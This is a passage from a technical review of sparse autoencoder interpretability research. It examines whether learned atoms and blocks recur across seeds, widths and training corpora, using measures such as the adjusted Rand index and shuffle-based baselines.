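The adjusted Rand index compares the partitions themselves. Of all pairs of atoms, let $P$ be the number that share a block in the first run, $Q$ the number that share a block in the second, and $T$ the number that share a block in both. With $n$ atoms, chance would give $E=PQ/\binom n2$ shared pairs on average, and the index is

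$$\frac{T-E}{\tfrac12(P+Q)-E}$$

The index is 1 for identical partitions and averages 0 for random partitions with the same block sizes. It requires both partitions to divide the same atoms. Two clusterings of one SAE meet this requirement. For two separately trained dictionaries, the atoms must be matched first, and atoms without a match are excluded.

For example, suppose run A learns four perpendicular atoms in four dimensions and groups them as {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Run B learns the same atoms but groups them as {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Run C learns the same two planes as run A, but with the atoms in each plane rotated by 45 degrees. With two active blocks, all three runs reconstruct every data point exactly.

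| | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the total space | 1 | 1 |
| Best cosine for each atom | 1 | 0.71 |
| Overlap of matched blocks | 0.5 | 1 |
| Adjusted Rand index | −0.5 | 1 |

Runs A and B find all the same atoms and the same total space, but their blocks have an average overlap of only 0.5, the same as two random planes in four dimensions. Runs A and C find the same blocks but different atoms.

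A full comparison should also cover when each block is active, because two runs could learn the same plane but use it for different data points. For single atoms, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) similarly counts a feature as shared only if the encoder and the decoder both match it to the same partner with a cosine above 0.7. For blocks, one could correlate the activation norms of matched blocks over the same data.

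### Single atoms across seeds

Most evidence on repeatability concerns single atoms. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. SAEs with about 131,000 atoms, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with 16,384 atoms each, changing only the initial weights. For each atom in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match, meaning an atom whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, an atom had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. Roughly half of the atoms, which they call stable, had a match in at least 95% of them, and about a tenth, which they call unstable, had a match in at most 5%.

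The share of unstable atoms levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens of training. Increasing the number of active atoms allowed per token from 32 to 80 raised the unstable share from 5% to 12%. SAEs with an ℓ1 penalty had almost no unstable atoms but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

The unstable atoms matter less to the model. They are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and removing four times as many unstable atoms as stable ones damaged the reconstruction less. Many unstable atoms respond to word fragments, such as "Tor" at the start of a word.

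Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that SAEs trained with different seeds often learn different bases for the same region of the activation space. They found that the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable atoms fitted another SAE's unstable atoms almost as well. But this is agreement about the total space, as between runs A and B, and that space is large. By an entropy-based measure, the unstable atoms span about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, and even a random subspace of 450 dimensions holds 59% of the squared length of an average direction. The result is consistent with a shared region but does not show that the region divides into the same small blocks each time.

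They also built a synthetic test with 100 true directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane. Atoms for the other 80 directions reappeared in almost every run, but atoms for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. That rate is too low to be explained by different choices of basis within the plane alone. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of up to 45.6 degrees, so nearly all the learned atoms would have a match if they lay in the plane and pointed in as many directions as the true ones. Some of them must therefore lie outside the plane, or they must cover only part of it.

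This lenient threshold also makes the atom rate a poor measure of whether runs find the same blocks. If four atoms are spaced evenly around a plane, each has a match in any copy of the set rotated within that plane, so an arbitrary basis looks perfectly stable. In three dimensions, identical blocks can instead look different. The atoms (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) span the same space as (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3, but no cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so all three atoms would count as missing.

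### Why larger dictionaries might keep the same atoms

Changing the number of atoms is a harder test than changing the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Leask and colleagues, who found that SAE features vary with dictionary size and concluded that these features are not canonical units. An atom in a small SAE often splits into more specific atoms in a larger one.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg give a theory in which many atoms should nevertheless persist. They assume that each representation is $f(x)=Az(x)$, where $A$ has $M$ atoms and the code $z(x)$ has at most $K$ nonzero coefficients, all positive. They also assume that every dictionary with up to $k$ active atoms satisfies the lower bound in Kong and Lucey's first assumption, with single atoms in place of blocks, so that each data point has only one such code.

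Their uniqueness theorem requires the codes to be $K$-rich. For every choice of $K$ atoms, consider the codes that occur and use only those atoms. Finitely many subspaces of dimension below $K$ must not be enough to contain them all. Suppose that a rival dictionary with $m$ atoms, at most $k$ of them active, reproduces every representation exactly. The rival must then equal $A$, up to the order of the atoms, if any one of these conditions holds:

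- $m=M$ and $k=K$
- $k<K$
- $m<M$ and $k<2K$

So no exact dictionary can use fewer active atoms than $A$, and an exact dictionary with fewer total atoms needs at least twice as many active atoms for some inputs. The theorem goes beyond older results, which compare only dictionaries of the same size and sparsity.

Block structure violates the richness condition. Suppose the atoms of a block always occur together, and choose $K$ atoms that include one atom of the block but not the others. No code in the data uses that atom without the rest of its block, so the codes supported on these $K$ atoms lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. The theorem therefore does not apply to block-structured data.

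A second theorem, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small to hold every atom. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that use atom $i$, with the atoms sorted from most to least common. A dictionary of $m$ atoms whose error is within a constant factor of the optimum approximately recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i\ \ge\ C\sum_{j>m}p_j$$

where $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. A larger dictionary leaves a smaller sum on the right, so it recovers more atoms and keeps the common ones. This theorem also excludes blocks, because it requires that each atom often occurs without any given other atom.

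### Tests across widths and training data

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In the 4,096-atom SAEs, 72.6% of atoms for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. When they matched atoms by the correlation of their activity instead, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

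These rates are much better than the theorem guarantees. If $p_i$ falls in proportion to $1/i^2$, the guarantee covers an unknown constant times $\sqrt m$ atoms. For $m=4{,}096$, $\sqrt m$ is 64, while about 2,900 atoms persisted. The theorem therefore predicts the direction of the result without predicting its size. A persistent atom may not correspond to one fixed direction, because the matches are separate for each larger SAE. Two matches can each lie 45 degrees from the original atom and still be perpendicular to each other.

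They next trained SAEs of 16,384 atoms on different collections of text, such as data sets built from Wikipedia and ones without it. Pairs of these SAEs shared 26–59% of their atoms. The principal components of the same data, used as a baseline, matched in at most 15% of cases (median 1%). This baseline is weak because there are at most 4,096 components, and those with nearly equal variances can rotate among themselves even when the subspace they span stays the same.

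Some features disappeared at medium widths and returned at larger ones. In the SAE with 512 atoms, one atom responded to 96% of the test words beginning with "ab" and to similar shares of other words beginning with "a". With 2,048 atoms, the general "a" atom responded to only 24% of the "ab" words, and a separate atom responded to the rest. With 131,072 atoms, a general atom again responded to 95% of them, alongside more specific atoms. The effect vanished when the smaller SAEs could use as many active atoms as the largest. Two runs can therefore group features differently because of their sparsity setting, even if both train well.

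### Optimistic and sceptical readings

| Result | Optimistic reading | Sceptical reading |
|---|---|---|
| 30% shared across seeds | Seeds agree on common atoms and differ on rare ones | An SAE gives a useful decomposition, not a list of the features a model uses |
| About 70% matched at every larger width | Small SAEs already contain true atoms | The SAEs share their data and objective, so they may share a bias |
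| 26–59% shared across corpora | Different texts have many atoms in common | At least 41% of the atoms depend on the choice of text |

Paulo and Belrose draw the sceptical conclusion in the first row. The optimistic readings follow from the recovery principle, and the GPT-2 results partly support them, since unstable atoms are rarer than stable ones. The number of stable atoms also grows with width. For the same GPT-2 layer, Gerasimov and colleagues report stable shares of 44.7% with 16,384 atoms and 43.2% with 65,536, an increase from about 7,300 stable atoms to 28,300. In one layer of the language model Pythia-160M, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47% over the same range of widths, but the number of stable atoms more than doubled.

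So the number of repeatable atoms can grow as an SAE gets wider, even if they make up a low percentage of its atoms. These atoms may not be the model's own units, and we can't tell from either the percentage or the number whether groups of atoms repeat. The comparisons of runs A, B and C show that atoms can repeat while their grouping into blocks changes, and that a block can span the same subspace in different runs even when its individual atoms differ.

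### Blocks and groups across seeds

No study found so far has matched the blocks learned by a block-trained autoencoder across seeds or widths. Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA with three seeds and report the standard deviations of its scores, including 4.4 points for family absorption and 0.5 for member prediction. Similar scores do not imply similar groups, since runs A and B have the same error but different groups. Fel and colleagues trained their featurizers with four different numbers of blocks and compared averages such as description length and stable rank. Matching the blocks of these existing models would test how much the blocks depend on width.

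For groups of ordinary SAE atoms, there is one small test. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a model that predicts protein structures. Five atoms of particular interest had no close match in other seeds. Four responded to places where a protein binds zinc, and one to a histidine (an amino acid) in the active part of certain enzymes. The researchers asked whether each might belong to a subspace that all seeds share:

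1. In each of three SAEs, they collected up to eight atoms whose activity correlated with that of the original atom at 0.15 or more, ignoring the sign.
2. They computed the subspace spanned by each group.
3. They averaged the squared cosines of the principal angles between the first SAE's group and those of the other two.

The five atoms scored 0.13 on average. Groups built the same way around detectors of single amino acids scored 0.36, and groups around atoms that had failed an interpretability test scored 0.23. Jedryszek and Crook therefore found no evidence of a shared subspace, though they tried only one group size and one correlation threshold.

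The average doesn't show how two groups are similar. In this model's 384 dimensions, two groups of eight would score about 0.14 if they shared one direction and were otherwise unrelated, but they could get the same score by being weakly similar in every direction. The individual angles would distinguish these cases. The score also depends on how the groups are formed. When the researchers found the amino-acid groups by matching the atoms' directions instead of their activity, the score rose from 0.36 to 0.85.

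### What chance alone would give

The simplest baseline is the average overlap between two random subspaces, which is $s/N$ for blocks of $s$ atoms in $N$ dimensions, or 0.02 for groups of eight in 384 dimensions. Jedryszek and Crook used this baseline and also checked that a rotated copy of a known plane scores 1. The score of 0.13 is well above the baseline but below the score of the uninterpretable atoms, so comparing it with the baseline alone would have been misleading.

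When the partition is learned, random groups of the learned atoms are a fairer baseline than random subspaces. Suppose two runs learn the same 60 atoms in 30 dimensions but assign them to blocks of three at random. Each block shares at least one atom with some block in the other run, so its best overlap is at least 1/3, whereas random subspaces average 0.1. A fair test keeps the atoms and block sizes of both runs, shuffles the atoms among the blocks many times, and repeats the matching after each shuffle. Only overlaps above the range produced by these shuffles are evidence that the runs agree on the grouping.

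Shuffling cannot detect a bias that the training method or the data introduce in every run. To check for such a bias, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the atoms were stable, although automatic explanations of them could still score well. The same control would suit blocks. If blocks repeated just as often in an untrained network, their repetition would be little evidence of what the trained network had learned.

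Some repeatable atoms mainly reflect the input. In the protein model, the atoms that recurred most reliably were each general detectors of one amino acid. Jedryszek and Crook note that SAEs find such detectors even in a protein language model with shuffled weights. By contrast, the unstable histidine atom was 114 times as likely to be active on the relevant histidines as on histidines in general. A filter for stable atoms would have kept only one of the five atoms for functional sites that passed their interpretability test.
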